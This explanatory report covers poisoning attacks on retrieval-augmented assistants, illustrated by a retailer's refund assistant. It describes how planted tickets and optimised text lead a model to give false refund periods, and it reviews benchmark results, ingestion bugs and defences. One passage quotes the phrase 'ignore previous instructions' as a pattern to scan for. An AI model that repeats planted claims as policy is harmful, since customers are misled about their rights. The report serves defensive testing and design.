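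That is a bigger loss than Geng and colleagues saw, perhaps because they aimed each planted text at several similar questions. A test that uses a single fixed wording could overstate the success of an attack that depends on that wording, or miss a ticket that works better with another.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, followed planted text through each stage. In their experiments, an attacker edits a product description to make a shopping assistant recommend the product. Earlier studies of these attacks assumed the search would still find the edited description. Yin and colleagues rebuilt the index after each edit, retrieved ten products, had a reranker keep five, and asked the model to recommend three. They tried seven attacks on 200 shopping queries with each of two retrievers. The table shows the averages for products that ranked tenth before the attack.

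| Planted text | Recommended if retrieval is guaranteed | Retrieved | Kept by the reranker | Recommended in the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed instruction (one attack) | 44% | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| Text refined by a language model (three attacks) | 50–57% | 88–95% | 43–68% | 40–54% |
| Text optimised with access to the model's parameters (three attacks) | 1–2% | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% |

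The fixed instruction did well when the researchers guaranteed retrieval. In the full test it failed mostly because it diluted the product description, so the search no longer found many of the edited products. One of the attacks refined by a language model did slightly better in the full test (54%) than with guaranteed retrieval (50%), because its text repeated the shopper's query, which raised its retrieval score.

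These attacks used instructions rather than false facts, and the researchers used a single small model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and generator, so readers can infer little about refund tickets from the percentages. The method is more useful because it shows where each attack failed.

The three teams reached different conclusions about reranking. Nie and colleagues found that older attacks became much less successful in a system that included it. Hu and colleagues found that it made little difference. With a reranker, their own attack still succeeded 78% of the time and AuthChain 55%. They explain that the order of the passages hardly affected the answer, which suggests that their reranker mostly rearranged passages the model would have read anyway. In the shopping tests, a reranker that only reordered the ten products raised the attacks' success by 16.5 percentage points on average, because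 some of the planted text influenced the reranker as well as the model. Passing on only the top five products reduced that increase by 4.6 points.

A reranker can therefore keep a planted ticket away from the model only if it discards passages, and even then it may rank the ticket highly enough to keep it. Having a reranker isn't enough to show that a system is safe.

### What the benchmarks cover

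A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tests for comparing systems or defences. The broadest one for poisoning is RSB (RAG Security Bench), from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). It tests 13 attacks and 7 defences on five public question sets, with 100 target questions for each category of attack. The attacks are designed to plant a false answer, make the system refuse to answer, or make it refuse whenever a question contains a trigger.

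RSB also repeats the tests after adding more texts with the correct answer, first on a medium scale and then on a large one. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. One version of CorruptRAG, which presents the true answer as outdated, remained more effective; its success rate fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. In the original collection, the system retrieved only one passage with the correct answer for most questions. The retailer has one official refund page, so its knowledge base is closer to the original collection than to the expanded versions.

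The benchmark is also useful for checking earlier claims. In its own study, the trigger attack Phantom caused refusals at least 93% of the time, but it caused none on Natural Questions in RSB. The benchmark's tests used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, so this doesn't prove the original result wrong, though it shows how much the success rate can depend on the set-up.

*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) tested a more complete application, which split documents into passages and was built with LangChain, a common framework for such systems. The researchers reworded all 119 questions. Most models had done better with the original wording, and the researchers suspected that the public questions had been in the models' training data. A company's own questions are less likely to be in that data.

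With a clean knowledge base, the default system gave the right answer to 75% of the questions. The researchers then planted one ordinary false document for each question, with no special optimisation, and sorted the answers into four groups:

| Answer contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Only the right answer | 43% |
| Only the false answer | 19% |
| Both | 18% |
| Neither | 19% |

Most of the optimised attacks made the system give only the false answer about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if mixed answers counted as successes. Planting two ordinary documents worked about as well as planting one optimised document. None of the ten settings tested, such as passage length and the number of passages retrieved, gave much protection, and the most protective combination made the system much less useful.

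*SafeRAG* (2025) covers some less obvious kinds of planted material in its four tasks: conflicting claims, hidden advertising, text that makes the model refuse, and "silver noise". For silver noise, the researchers took the statement in the genuine sources that best matched the question, had a language model write ten variations, and kept eight that didn't repeat each other. Even if every variation is true, they can make the answer incomplete. For example, eight tickets that correctly say "refunds within 30 days" could fill the prompt and push out the passage that says sale items are excluded.

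PoisonArena, the benchmark in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), has several attackers compete over the same question. It uses 100 questions from each of two public sets, with eight plausible wrong answers to each question. People reviewed the wrong answers so that none would be much easier to plant than the others. Such competition is realistic when a customer asks which shoe brand lasts longest, because several manufacturers would like to influence the answer, but it matters less when the customer asks about the refund period.

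| Benchmark | Most useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RSB | Comparing many attacks and defences, and seeing the effect of extra true passages | By default, the top five results go to the model without reranking |
| Rag 'n Roll | Testing a whole application with splitting and reworded questions | Newer models, since its default was Llama 3 8B |
| SafeRAG | Noise, conflict, advertising and refusals | Questions that the attacker couldn't prepare for |
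| PoisonArena | Rival attackers with different false answers | Attempts to make the system refuse |

Xu and colleagues reviewed 15 studies whose main purpose was evaluation, and 14 of them mainly used questions or cases fixed in advance. The other study was about extracting private data from a knowledge base, not planting false answers. Fixed questions don't match the situation at a support desk, where a ticket is filed before the questions are asked. PoisonArena partly addresses this by testing reworded versions of its questions.

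Benchmarks also tend not to test how planted text gets into the knowledge base. RSB assumes that an attacker can add any text, and Rag 'n Roll assumes that the system then indexes it correctly. At the retailer, a planted claim must first get through a web form, a support agent's reply and a nightly export. A benchmark can help someone choose a reranker or a model, but it can't show whether those steps would stop a stranger's ticket.

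### A test with marker documents

The retailer can answer that question by planting a harmless *marker document* and tracking it. This is a test document with a detail that appears nowhere else in the knowledge base, so anyone can recognise it in a search result or an answer. In the inventory of write access, a marker showed which channels were open, but here it also has to compete with other documents to be retrieved for real questions.

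For its marker, the retailer uses an ordinary jacket-return ticket that mentions a 47-day refund period. A 90-day period would be a poor choice because old tickets about a Christmas promotion may already mention it.

1. **Copy the system.** Make a private copy of the index with the same splitting, embedding model, retriever, reranker, prompt and language model as the live assistant. Only the testers should be able to question it.
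2. **Draw the questions.** Take a random sample of 200 refund questions from recent conversations. Remove personal details but keep the spelling mistakes and any earlier messages. Someone who hasn't seen the sample should write the marker.
3. **Run the questions without the marker.** Note how many answers are right, and confirm that none mentions 47 days.
4. **Submit the marker.** Send it through the public web form from an ordinary customer's account, and let support staff handle it as usual. Before the nightly job runs, block that ticket from the live index and allow it into the copy.
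5. **Check ingestion.** Search the copy for "47 days". Record which passages contain it and whether the author's details came with them.
6. **Run the same questions again.** Start a new conversation for each. Record whether the retriever returned the marker, whether the reranker kept it, and whether the answer repeated it.
7. **Clean up.** Delete the ticket and the copy, then check that nothing reached the live index.

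If the ticket system can't exclude an individual ticket from the live index, the marker must not contain a false refund period. It can use an invented name for the returns form instead. This is a weaker test because the name doesn't contradict the official policy, but no customer would lose money over it.

Support staff should answer the marker ticket normally because their reply may become part of the indexed text. They will probably correct the ticket's 47-day refund claim by writing that the period is 30 days. The model can receive both the claim and the correction if the splitter keeps them in one passage, but if it separates them, the system may retrieve the claim alone. A tester can't find this out by pasting the marker straight into the index.

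Keeping the four records separate is important because the same result can have different causes. If no answer mentions 47 days, the model may have read the ticket and preferred the official policy, which is good. But the nightly export may have failed, in which case we can't conclude anything about the assistant's safety from the test.

Someone should also read every answer whose prompt contained the marker and sort it into the four groups from Rag 'n Roll. An automatic search for "47" would also count answers that give the right period and only mention the ticket. Such mixed answers can be common. In the simple system that Nie and colleagues tested, PoisonedRAG succeeded 88% of the time with GPT-4o, while the right answer appeared in 33% of responses. These figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the responses must have contained both answers.

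### Working out the retailer's result

Suppose that by the time of the test the retailer has a reranker that chooses three passages out of ten. The marker ticket enters the copied index, and the 200 questions give these results:

| Stage | Questions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 12 | 6.0% | 3.5–10.2% |
| Kept by the reranker | 10 | 5.0% | 2.7–9.0% |
| Repeated as the refund period | 9 | 4.5% | 2.4–8.3% |

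A different sample of 200 questions would give slightly different numbers. The interval shows how far the true rate could reasonably lie from the measured one. For small counts, the *Wilson interval* is a good choice. With *p* as the measured share, *n* as the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 9 answers out of 200, *p* is 0.045, which gives

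(0.0546 ± 0.0303) / 1.0192 = 0.024 to 0.083

or about 2.4% to 8.3%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), would give 1.6% to 7.4%. It works badly when the count is near zero, and if no answer had repeated the marker it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as though 200 questions could prove perfect safety. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 200 runs up to 1.9%.

Asking more different questions narrows the interval. If 45 answers out of 1,000 repeated the marker, the rate would still be 4.5%, but the interval would be 3.4% to 6.0%. Asking the same 200 questions five times doesn't have this effect, because it only shows how much the model's answers vary between runs.

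The calculation also assumes a random sample of refund questions, so the 4.5% doesn't apply to questions about delivery or suede. Even among refund questions, the average can hide a much higher rate on one topic. Suppose 20 of the 200 customers asked about returning a gift without a receipt, which the official pages don't cover, and five of the nine bad answers went to them. The rate would be 25% for those customers and about 2% for the other 180. The retailer would learn more by reading the nine questions than by calculating the overall rate more precisely.

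The interval also doesn't measure how much tickets differ. This test used one marker, and another employee's ticket might reach 2 questions or 40. A better test would use perhaps five tickets by different people, each about a different kind of return, and run them one at a time. Running two together afterwards would show whether repetition makes the claim more convincing, as the Rag 'n Roll results suggest it might.

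The same questions can show whether a change has helped. Suppose the retailer adjusts its retriever, and the number of answers that repeat the marker falls from nine to two. The testers should compare the answers question by question. Eight bad answers might have become good and one good answer bad. If the adjustment had no real effect, a split at least that uneven among nine changed answers would occur about 4% of the time. The testers should also check how many of the 200 answers are correct, because a system that refuses every refund question would never repeat the marker.

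### What a determined attacker could add

The test shows that a stranger's ordinary ticket can get from the web form into the answer a customer receives. It also shows the retailer roughly how much damage an honest but mistaken customer could do, though it doesn't put an upper limit on the damage from someone trying to cause harm.

A determined attacker can do more than the tester, who submitted one plain ticket. The attacker can submit many. The retailer's assistant is open to the public, so the attacker can also ask it questions, see which tickets affected the answers and try again. Better-prepared text can make a very large difference too; in Nie and colleagues' fuller system, results ranged from 13% to 92%.

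In the retailer's test, the model repeated the marker for nine of the ten questions where the marker was retrieved. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate (the interval is 60% to 98%), but the overall rate seems to have been low because the marker was rarely retrieved. Such an attacker would probably gain most by getting planted text retrieved more often, which could raise the overall rate well above 4.5%.

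The testers can estimate how much better without writing any attack text. On the private copy, they replace the lowest-ranked passage in each of the 200 prompts with the marker, regardless of what the retriever found, and ask the questions again. If 120 answers now repeat the 47-day period, better retrieval alone could raise the rate from 4.5% to about 60%. A more persuasive passage might raise it further, since the marker is a plain claim. If only 10 answers repeat the 47-day period, the retailer has some evidence that the model handles this kind of conflict well, but not that it would resist a passage presented as a policy update.

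Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, it may be worth paying specialists to attack the private copy with full knowledge of its defences. Xu and colleagues found that even researchers had tested few defences against an attacker who knew about them. They recommend that every evaluation report what the attacker knew and could access, how much text the attacker could plant, how the system was configured, and whether the attacker adapted to the defences. It should also give the uncertainty of the results and the effect on ordinary answers and speed. The retailer's report would say that the attacker could plant one ticket, knew nothing about the system and had no second attempt, and that 9 out of 200 answers were bad.

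## Controlling what enters the index

The retailer's marker ticket, with its 47-day refund period, went from a public web form into the index without anyone approving it. Several controls along that route could have kept it out or limited its reach, and none of them requires software that can tell whether a customer's claim is true. Trail of Bits argues that no algorithm can do that flawlessly, and that any useful RAG system will eventually index some misleading text.

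### From the web form to the index

The retailer should first verify the sender by requiring a login or an order number that matches the sender's email address. It should still answer unverified tickets, which may come from customers who have lost access to their accounts, but index only tickets from verified customers. Someone with a real order can still write a false ticket. Verification mainly makes it harder for one person to pose as several customers. In one of Trail of Bits' scenarios, an attacker uses a set of fake accounts to post an entire forum discussion.

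The software then extracts the text, and it should keep only what a person would see on the screen. Cleaning can also remove too much. Ask Astro stripped boilerplate from GitHub discussions by deleting everything between a fixed opening phrase and the last appearance of a fixed closing phrase. If a discussion contained the boilerplate, a later commenter could repeat the closing phrase and cause other people's comments in between to be deleted, including any correction. The project has fixed this bug. Trail of Bits recommends testing every such step with real documents, unusual cases and simulated attacks.

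Before splitting the ticket into passages, the software should attach a provenance record to it, then copy that record to every passage. The record must include the ticket number, the channel, the date, whether a customer or an employee wrote the words, and who approved them, if anyone did. These details must come from the ticket system's own fields. Software often searches the text for the company's email address or an employee's username instead, which is unreliable because a customer can type those too.

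Tickets are awkward to label because they mix two people's words. If the software splits a ticket wherever the speaker changes, every label will be right, but the customer's "90 days" will be separated from the employee's correction. Indexing only the employees' replies avoids most of this. It also removes the easiest way for an outsider to plant a false claim, since they would now have to get an employee to write it.

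The trust level follows from the provenance record. Three levels would be enough for the retailer: text that a manager has approved, text that an employee wrote but nobody reviewed, and text from outside. A passage or summary that draws on several sources should get the lowest level among them. Otherwise, a well-written summary of customers' tickets could pass for company policy.

Sources can also earn trust through their record. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a public scoreboard that rates each data source, using feedback from the language-model services that use it. This could work for a few large sources with long records, but most of the retailer's customers write only once or twice, so they would have no record to judge. Ratings could also mislead, because a customer who had just been promised 90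 days might well rate the answer highly.

New text should next wait in *quarantine*, a store that the live assistant can't search. The software could fetch a forum post again after a week and index it only if it is still there and unchanged. That would stop front-running, which relies on deleting the post right after the crawler's visit. But a polite, incorrect post about refunds would probably survive the week, because moderators mostly look for spam and abuse. Trail of Bits warns developers not to rely on forum moderators for accuracy, since the moderators' goals may differ from the developers' own.

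During the wait, software can also scan for hidden instructions. Schneider suggests starting with simple patterns for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and adding a trained classifier for subtler ones. A ticket containing only the claim that the refund period is 90 days will pass both checks, because it contains no instructions.

Limiting how much one source can add makes it harder to flood the index. The retailer might accept two passages from any ticket and ten a month from any customer, so that a rambling ticket can't become nine passages. But in the published attacks, one passage was often enough to change an answer, so the limit only stops an attacker from gaining influence by repeating a claim.

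Passages should have expiry dates too. The article about the Christmas promotion should leave the index on the day the offer ends, and a ticket might stay for a year. Expiry dates probably protect more against forgotten documents than against attackers, who can file a new ticket. For policy pages, the date should trigger a review instead of a deletion, because deleting a page could remove the index's only true statement of the refund period.

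The strictest check belongs where tickets become a help article, because customers will read the article as the retailer's own word. The reviewer needs to see the draft, the conversations behind it and any policy page on the same subject. If she approves the draft, her name and the date go into the provenance record.

### Checking the figures

A vector store by itself is unlikely to flag a changed number, such as a different refund period, because the change barely alters the passage's embedding. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) compared 174 pairs of government-style passages that were identical except for one figure. The average cosine similarity within a pair was 0.999 with one embedding model and 0.998 with the other. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity at 0.9998.

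Many embedding models produce a passage's embedding by averaging the representations of its *n* tokens. If a new figure changes *t* of those, and no single one moves by more than *B*, then

‖f(d′) − f(d)‖ ≤ (t/n) · B

In a policy passage of 100 tokens where "30" is a single token, changing it to "90" moves the average by at most a hundredth of *B*. This limit doesn't depend on how much the number changes. Patil presents this as a proof, but it assumes that the other tokens' representations stay the same, and in modern embedding models each token's representation depends on its neighbours. The measurements are better evidence. They mean that a doctored copy of the returns policy would rank almost exactly where the real one does, and that a filter for unusual embeddings would have almost nothing to detect.

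Patil's alternative is to read the numbers directly. The software extracts each figure, uses 120 hand-written patterns to work out what it refers to, and compares it with a registry of figures from other sources. It also flags values that change outside the usual schedule, such as a tax threshold that changes mid-year. In a test, the system caught all 430 attacks based on real US tax documents, while defences that rely on embeddings missed 79% to 90%. Patil designed the attacks and the patterns around the same kind of document, so other material would be harder. Even on 12 government-style passages containing 25 figures that mattered, the software extracted five extra ones.

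The retailer could copy the idea with a registry of perhaps 20 figures, such as the refund period, the warranty period and the delivery charges. Quarantine would then hold any text that gives a different refund period. It would also hold an honest ticket that says "I bought this 90 days ago", but this does little harm because the ticket is only delayed. A claim without a number, such as "you can return it whenever you like", would get through.

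The registry should contain only figures from the policy pages. Patil's registry draws on the whole document collection, and a claim passes if more than 80% of the other sources agree with it. Under that rule, nine old tickets about the Christmas promotion would override the retailer's one returns policy.

### One mixed index or two

Once passages have trust levels, the retailer has to decide how the search should use them. It could keep everything in one index and give reviewed text a bonus:

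s′(q, d) = s(q, d) + b · r(d)

Here r(d) is 1 for a reviewed passage and 0 for any other, and *b* is the size of the bonus. For the jacket question, with k = 3, the scores would change like this:

| Passage | No bonus | b = 0.05 | b = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Returns policy | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Article on exchanges | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Article on delivery times | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

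A small bonus moves the ticket from first place to second, where the model still receives it. A bonus of 0.16 pushes it out of the top three but would make the answer about suede worse, so no single value of *b* suits both questions. If the forum post that explains how to remove the stain scores 0.74, and three reviewed pages about shoes score 0.66, 0.63 and 0.61, the 0.16 bonus lifts all three pages above the post.

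The alternative is to separate the sources. The system searches only the 1,000 reviewed passages for questions about policy, and searches everything for all other questions. The planted ticket can no longer appear in the answer about the jacket, however well it matches the question. A filter on a mixed index gives the same result, as long as every search applies the filter and every passage has the right label.

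If a developer forgets the filter in a new feature, the tickets return to the search results without anyone noticing, whereas a feature connected only to the reviewed index can't retrieve them. Schneider describes the same choice for businesses that store private documents for several customers. Many vector stores rely on the application to add the filter to each search, while separate indexes cost more and take more work to run.

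Separation within one database can also fail. Trail of Bits found a bug in the database software that Ask Astro used, since fixed by the software's developers, that let a specially written question fetch documents from two collections at once. The bug threatened private documents more than other people's answers, but it is a reason to keep customers' tickets on a different server from anything the public can search.

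With separate indexes, the assistant loses access to knowledge that exists only in tickets. In the retailer's test, five of the 20 customers who asked about gifts without a receipt got the false refund period. Separate indexes would prevent this, but no policy page covers the subject, so the assistant would have to pass all 20 customers to an employee, including those whom a genuine ticket could have helped. The retailer could restore those answers by writing and approving a page about gifts. Practical fixes, such as how to free the zip on a particular jacket, would also need approved pages if support staff have only ever explained them in replies.

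Separation also needs a *router*, software that decides which questions are about policy. Suppose it recognises 95% of refund questions. For the other 5%, the system searches every document. If 4.5% of those questions get the false period, as in the test, the overall rate falls from 4.5% to about 0.2%, or one refund question in 440. The true rate would probably be higher, because a router tends to miss questions that are vague or cover two subjects, such as "The zip broke after six weeks, what can I do?"

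It is therefore safer to treat every question as a policy question unless the router is confident that it is about a topic such as cleaning or sizing. Routing mistakes will then more often leave a customer without a tip about suede than give her a false refund period. When the assistant does search everything, that search should include the reviewed pages. Otherwise, if the router misclassifies a refund question, the assistant will find only tickets and forum posts, with no reviewed page to contradict a planted one.

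### What a signature proves

Some researchers have proposed cryptographic records of where a passage came from. In Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol by Shukla and Joshi, every retrieved passage comes with a digital signature and a proof that it belongs to an approved snapshot of the knowledge base. According to *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026), the system accepts a claim in an answer only if all the passages that support it pass the check. Otherwise it declines to answer.

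The proof relies on a *Merkle tree*. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. For four passages with fingerprints h₁ to h₄, the software computes

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and the operator signs the root. To show that passage 1 belongs to the signed collection, the system supplies h₂ and h₃₄, and anyone can recompute the root and compare. A collection of *n* passages needs about log₂ n fingerprints per proof, so the retailer's 200,000 passages would need only 18.

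If someone breaks into the vector store and changes "30 days" to "90 days" in the returns policy, the check detects the change. The planted ticket still passes, because the nightly job collected it, signed it along with everything else and stored it unaltered. The proof correctly shows where the ticket came from and that nobody has changed it since. Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, a transcript of a talk, makes the same point, that the method catches only tampering after the signing. The speaker hoped it would stop 58% to 60% of attacks, but gave no test to support that figure.

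A signature also does not stop a dishonest insider. Patil points out that an employee with a valid key can change a figure and sign the new version.

Signatures would be more useful to the retailer if they recorded approval. The nightly job could sign tickets with one key, and the policy manager could sign approved pages with another that the job can't use. For refund questions, the assistant would accept only passages with the manager's signature. This would keep tickets out of refund answers even if somebody had mislabelled one, but it would still depend on the manager approving only correct pages.

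*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) spreads approval over a group of experts. One member proposes a text with its sources, and the others check the text against the sources and vote. Each vote is a zero or a one, encrypted so that the group can add up the votes and decrypt only the total. If at least 70% approve, the text enters the database, and a blockchain (a shared record that no single member can quietly rewrite) stores fingerprints of the text and its sources. Under that rule, if only the retailer's two policy editors voted, both would have to approve.

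D-RAG also hides who proposed a text, as in blind peer review, so that reviewers judge only the content. That would be a drawback for the retailer, which needs to know who wrote a false refund period. The experiments didn't include an attack. They showed that the cryptography for a vote takes less than 0.6 seconds with up to 100 members, which is little compared with the time each member needs to read the text first. A second blockchain, which retrieves and ranks documents for each question, took two minutes with 20 computers and five with 100. The researchers ran the computers' work one after another, so a real network would be faster, but a customer won't wait anything like that long.

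Liu and colleagues have an expert committee score documents before the system uses them. They note that a high score shows only that the committee endorsed a document, which could still be wrong. These designs make most sense for groups such as hospitals that share documents but have no common authority. The retailer already has a manager who decides the refund period, so it would get most of the benefit from an ordinary database with restricted access and a log of changes.

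### How little research covers this stage

The research literature offers few alternatives to D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers. Xu and colleagues sorted 135 works on RAG security into 64 on attacks, 56 on defences and 15 on evaluation. They found three mismatches between what attackers do and what defenders have prepared for.

First, 42 of the 64 attacks begin before retrieval, when someone plants or changes a document, but only 4 of the 56 defences act at that stage. Two of those four trace a bad answer back to its source after the harm is done, so only D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers control what enters the index.

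Of the 64 attacks, 31 target questions or records that the attacker doesn't know in advance, but only 2 of the 56 defences and 1 of the 15 evaluations cover them. Both of those defences protect private data from leaking, so none of the 56 is classed as protecting unknown future questions from planted falsehoods, which is the protection a support desk needs. The 31 attacks include some that try to extract private data, so the gap for poisoning alone is somewhat smaller.

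The third mismatch is that many defences search for text that stands out from its surroundings, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits in. Xu and colleagues recommend relying more on provenance and on how a passage behaves across many questions.

These counts come from a curated sample. From 552 eligible works, experts chose 132 that added something distinct, such as a new mechanism or setting, then found three more by following citations. This selection could leave out further variations on a familiar defence, so the counts don't give the proportions of the whole field. Each work is also counted only once, under its main purpose. For example, the survey lists Patil's system under defences that act after retrieval, although the system can also check documents as they enter the index. The survey covers only papers, so it leaves out the review queues that companies such as Intercom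 already sell. The shortage is of tested methods, and many of the controls a retailer needs are ordinary editorial ones.

### Official and industry guidance

In 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, added "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" (LLM08) to its top ten for language-model applications. Schneider discusses the entry mainly in connection with leaks. Someone who steals the stored embeddings may recover 50% to 70% of the original words, and weak access controls can let one company's search return another's documents. The same list covers data and model poisoning separately, as LLM04. Operators who have to describe the risk to an auditor or a supplier can use the common names for attacks in MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and in the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute.

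Schneider advises treating knowledge-base documents like code, which means accepting them only from verified sources, recording what entered and when, and keeping a change log that nobody can edit. Trail of Bits puts more weight on human review. It wants reviewers to keep checking the stored text for inaccuracies and the provenance record to include their decisions.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

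The retailer may not have time to read all those tickets. If it closes 300 a day and each takes two minutes to review, reading them all would take ten hours a day. Reading a random 5% would take half an hour, but reviewers would have a 95% chance of missing a single planted ticket. Even if someone planted ten, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

But if unreviewed tickets can't supply policy answers, the retailer has to review only the ones it wants to promote to the reviewed index. If six tickets a day contain a fix that no article covers, and each takes ten minutes to check and rewrite, the review takes an hour a day. When the reviewer falls behind, customers wait longer for new articles but aren't given a false refund period in the meantime.

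The first batch is harder to review because Fin can draft up to 200 snippets from a month of conversations. Reviewing 200 at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours, so the reviewer will be tempted to accept them in bulk. She could start with those that mention a figure in the registry or a subject on the list of costly questions, and leave the rest in quarantine.

The unreviewed tickets and forum posts still need some protection because they remain searchable for questions about cleaning and repairs, where a false tip can ruin a pair of suede shoes.

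## Limiting what a planted passage can do to the answer

After the assistant retrieves a planted tip about suede, software can still limit the tip's effect on the answer. It can remove passages that look suspicious, favour those that agree with the majority, or have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the results. These methods work only if planted passages are few or look different from genuine ones.

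These defenses can also make an unpoisoned system less accurate by discarding the passage that holds the right answer. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate and *clean accuracy*, the share of questions a system answers correctly when nobody has planted anything.

### Removing passages that look suspicious

Attackers who plant several passages for one question usually make them very similar. On MS-MARCO, Kim, Lee and Koo (*Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, 2025) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between genuine ones. Their defence, RAGDefender, looks for these near-copies.

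For a question about a single fact, RAGDefender first sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by similarity. It then picks the five most distinctive words in the whole set. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it treats the larger group as planted. Otherwise, it treats the smaller group as planted. The size of that group, N, is its estimate of how many passages to remove. Finally, it finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages (or one pair if N is 1) and removes the N passages that feature most strongly in those pairs.

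In a test on Natural Questions with four planted passages for every genuine one, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. Clean accuracy fell by 2% on Gemini and didn't measurably change on the other models. The method needs no extra model calls and takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. It was much less effective in BlendedRAG, one of three other RAG designs that Kim and colleagues tried, where the average attack success rate fell only from 90% to 62%.

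A single planted ticket is a harder case. Each group contains at least one passage, so RAGDefender always removes something, even from a clean set. When N is 1, it drops one passage from the most similar pair, with no way to tell which one was planted. For the jacket question, that pair could well be the returns policy and the ticket. Kim and colleagues report one result with a single planted passage, a 20% success rate on HotpotQA, where RAGDefender uses a different grouping rule.

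Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They expect genuine passages to resemble one another, and a planted passage to resemble the question but not much else. In their data, the average similarity was 0.82 among genuine passages and 0.35 between planted and genuine ones. GRADA retrieves ten passages instead of five and links each pair, *a* and *b*, with the weight

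w = max( sim(a, b) − 0.4 × [ sim(a, q) + sim(b, q) ], 0 )

The subtraction penalises passages that mimic the question *q*. Scores then spread along the links, much as in Google's PageRank algorithm, so a passage ranks highly if other high-ranking passages resemble it. The model receives the top five passages.

With one planted passage and GPT-3.5, GRADA cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 56% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 59% to 10% on HotpotQA. Two ordinary rerankers reduced the Natural Questions rate only to 52% and 47%. GRADA makes no extra model calls and added about 0.05 seconds per question. Clean accuracy rose slightly on Natural Questions but fell from 64% to 50% on HotpotQA. The articles needed to answer one HotpotQA question may have little in common, so ranking passages by their resemblance to each other can exclude a necessary one.

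So RAGDefender penalises a passage for resembling other passages, while GRADA favours it. Which rule works better depends on how many passages were planted, which the operator doesn't know. A refund ticket also has a lot in common with a refund policy, so GRADA might well keep it.

TrustRAG, by Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), is designed to handle both cases. (An unrelated expert-committee system has the same name.) A clustering stage divides the passages into two groups and removes the tighter one, unless its members share too few words to be near-copies. This stage is designed to leave a single planted passage in place. The model then generates text about the question from its internal knowledge, compares that text with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict, and selects which source to use.

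The comparison stage provides most of the protection against a single planted passage. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, clustering alone reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 50%, and adding the comparison stage reduced it to 9%. With the largest number of planted passages tested, clustering alone reduced it from 98% to 6%.

Clean accuracy rose from 71% to 82%. But the same model could answer 70% of these questions without documents, so it had plenty of knowledge to check the passages against. On HotpotQA it could answer only 38% without documents, and the attack succeeded 18% of the time despite both stages. Harder questions may explain part of that difference. Still, a model that has never seen the retailer's refund period can't write down anything useful about it.

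TrustRAG makes three model calls per question and roughly doubles the response time. Zhang and colleagues found it effective against most attacks in their RSB benchmark, but they also saw in its logs that the clustering stage often removed every retrieved passage, even when all were genuine. If this removed the returns policy, the retailer's assistant would have to guess or decline to answer.

### Favouring passages that agree with the majority

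*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares passages by how they change the internal state of a second model. It gives this model the question alone and records its internal state, a long list of numbers. It then gives the model the question with each passage in turn and records how the numbers change. Subtracting the average change removes most of the effect of the passages' shared topic.

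The software next finds the centre of the remaining changes using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, because a minority of extreme values can't move it far. It scores each passage by its distance from the centre and from its nearest neighbours, then passes on at most half of them (rounded up), starting with the closest.

With one planted passage among ten, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 40% to 4% with Mistral 7B and from 38% to 3% with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect on clean accuracy varied widely. On MS-MARCO, accuracy stayed at 82% with Mistral but fell from 86% to 72% with Llama. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA also fell, from 76% to 61%. The main model still answers once, but the second model processes the question eleven times.

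Quan and colleagues also prove that RAGSentinel will remove every planted passage if they make up less than half of the retrieved set and their effects differ enough from those of the genuine passages. An operator can't check the second condition on a live question without already knowing which passages are false. A passage with a changed refund period might not meet it. In Patil's tests, altering one figure hardly moved a passage's embedding, although RAGSentinel measures something slightly different.

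Genuine passages can also outnumber planted ones without a majority contradicting the lie. Two of the top three passages for the jacket question are genuine, but only one gives 30 days.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG prevents planted passages from affecting how the model interprets the others, without trying to identify which passages are planted. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) retrieve ten passages and normally put each one in its own prompt. The model answers from that passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.

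For multiple-choice questions, the answer with the most votes wins. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "30 days" and "You have 30 days to return it" are different strings that give the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from every answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing any passage.

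Another version combines the answers one word at a time. The model produces a separate set of probabilities for the next word from each passage, and the software adds up each word's probabilities and usually chooses the word with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, however persuasive it is.

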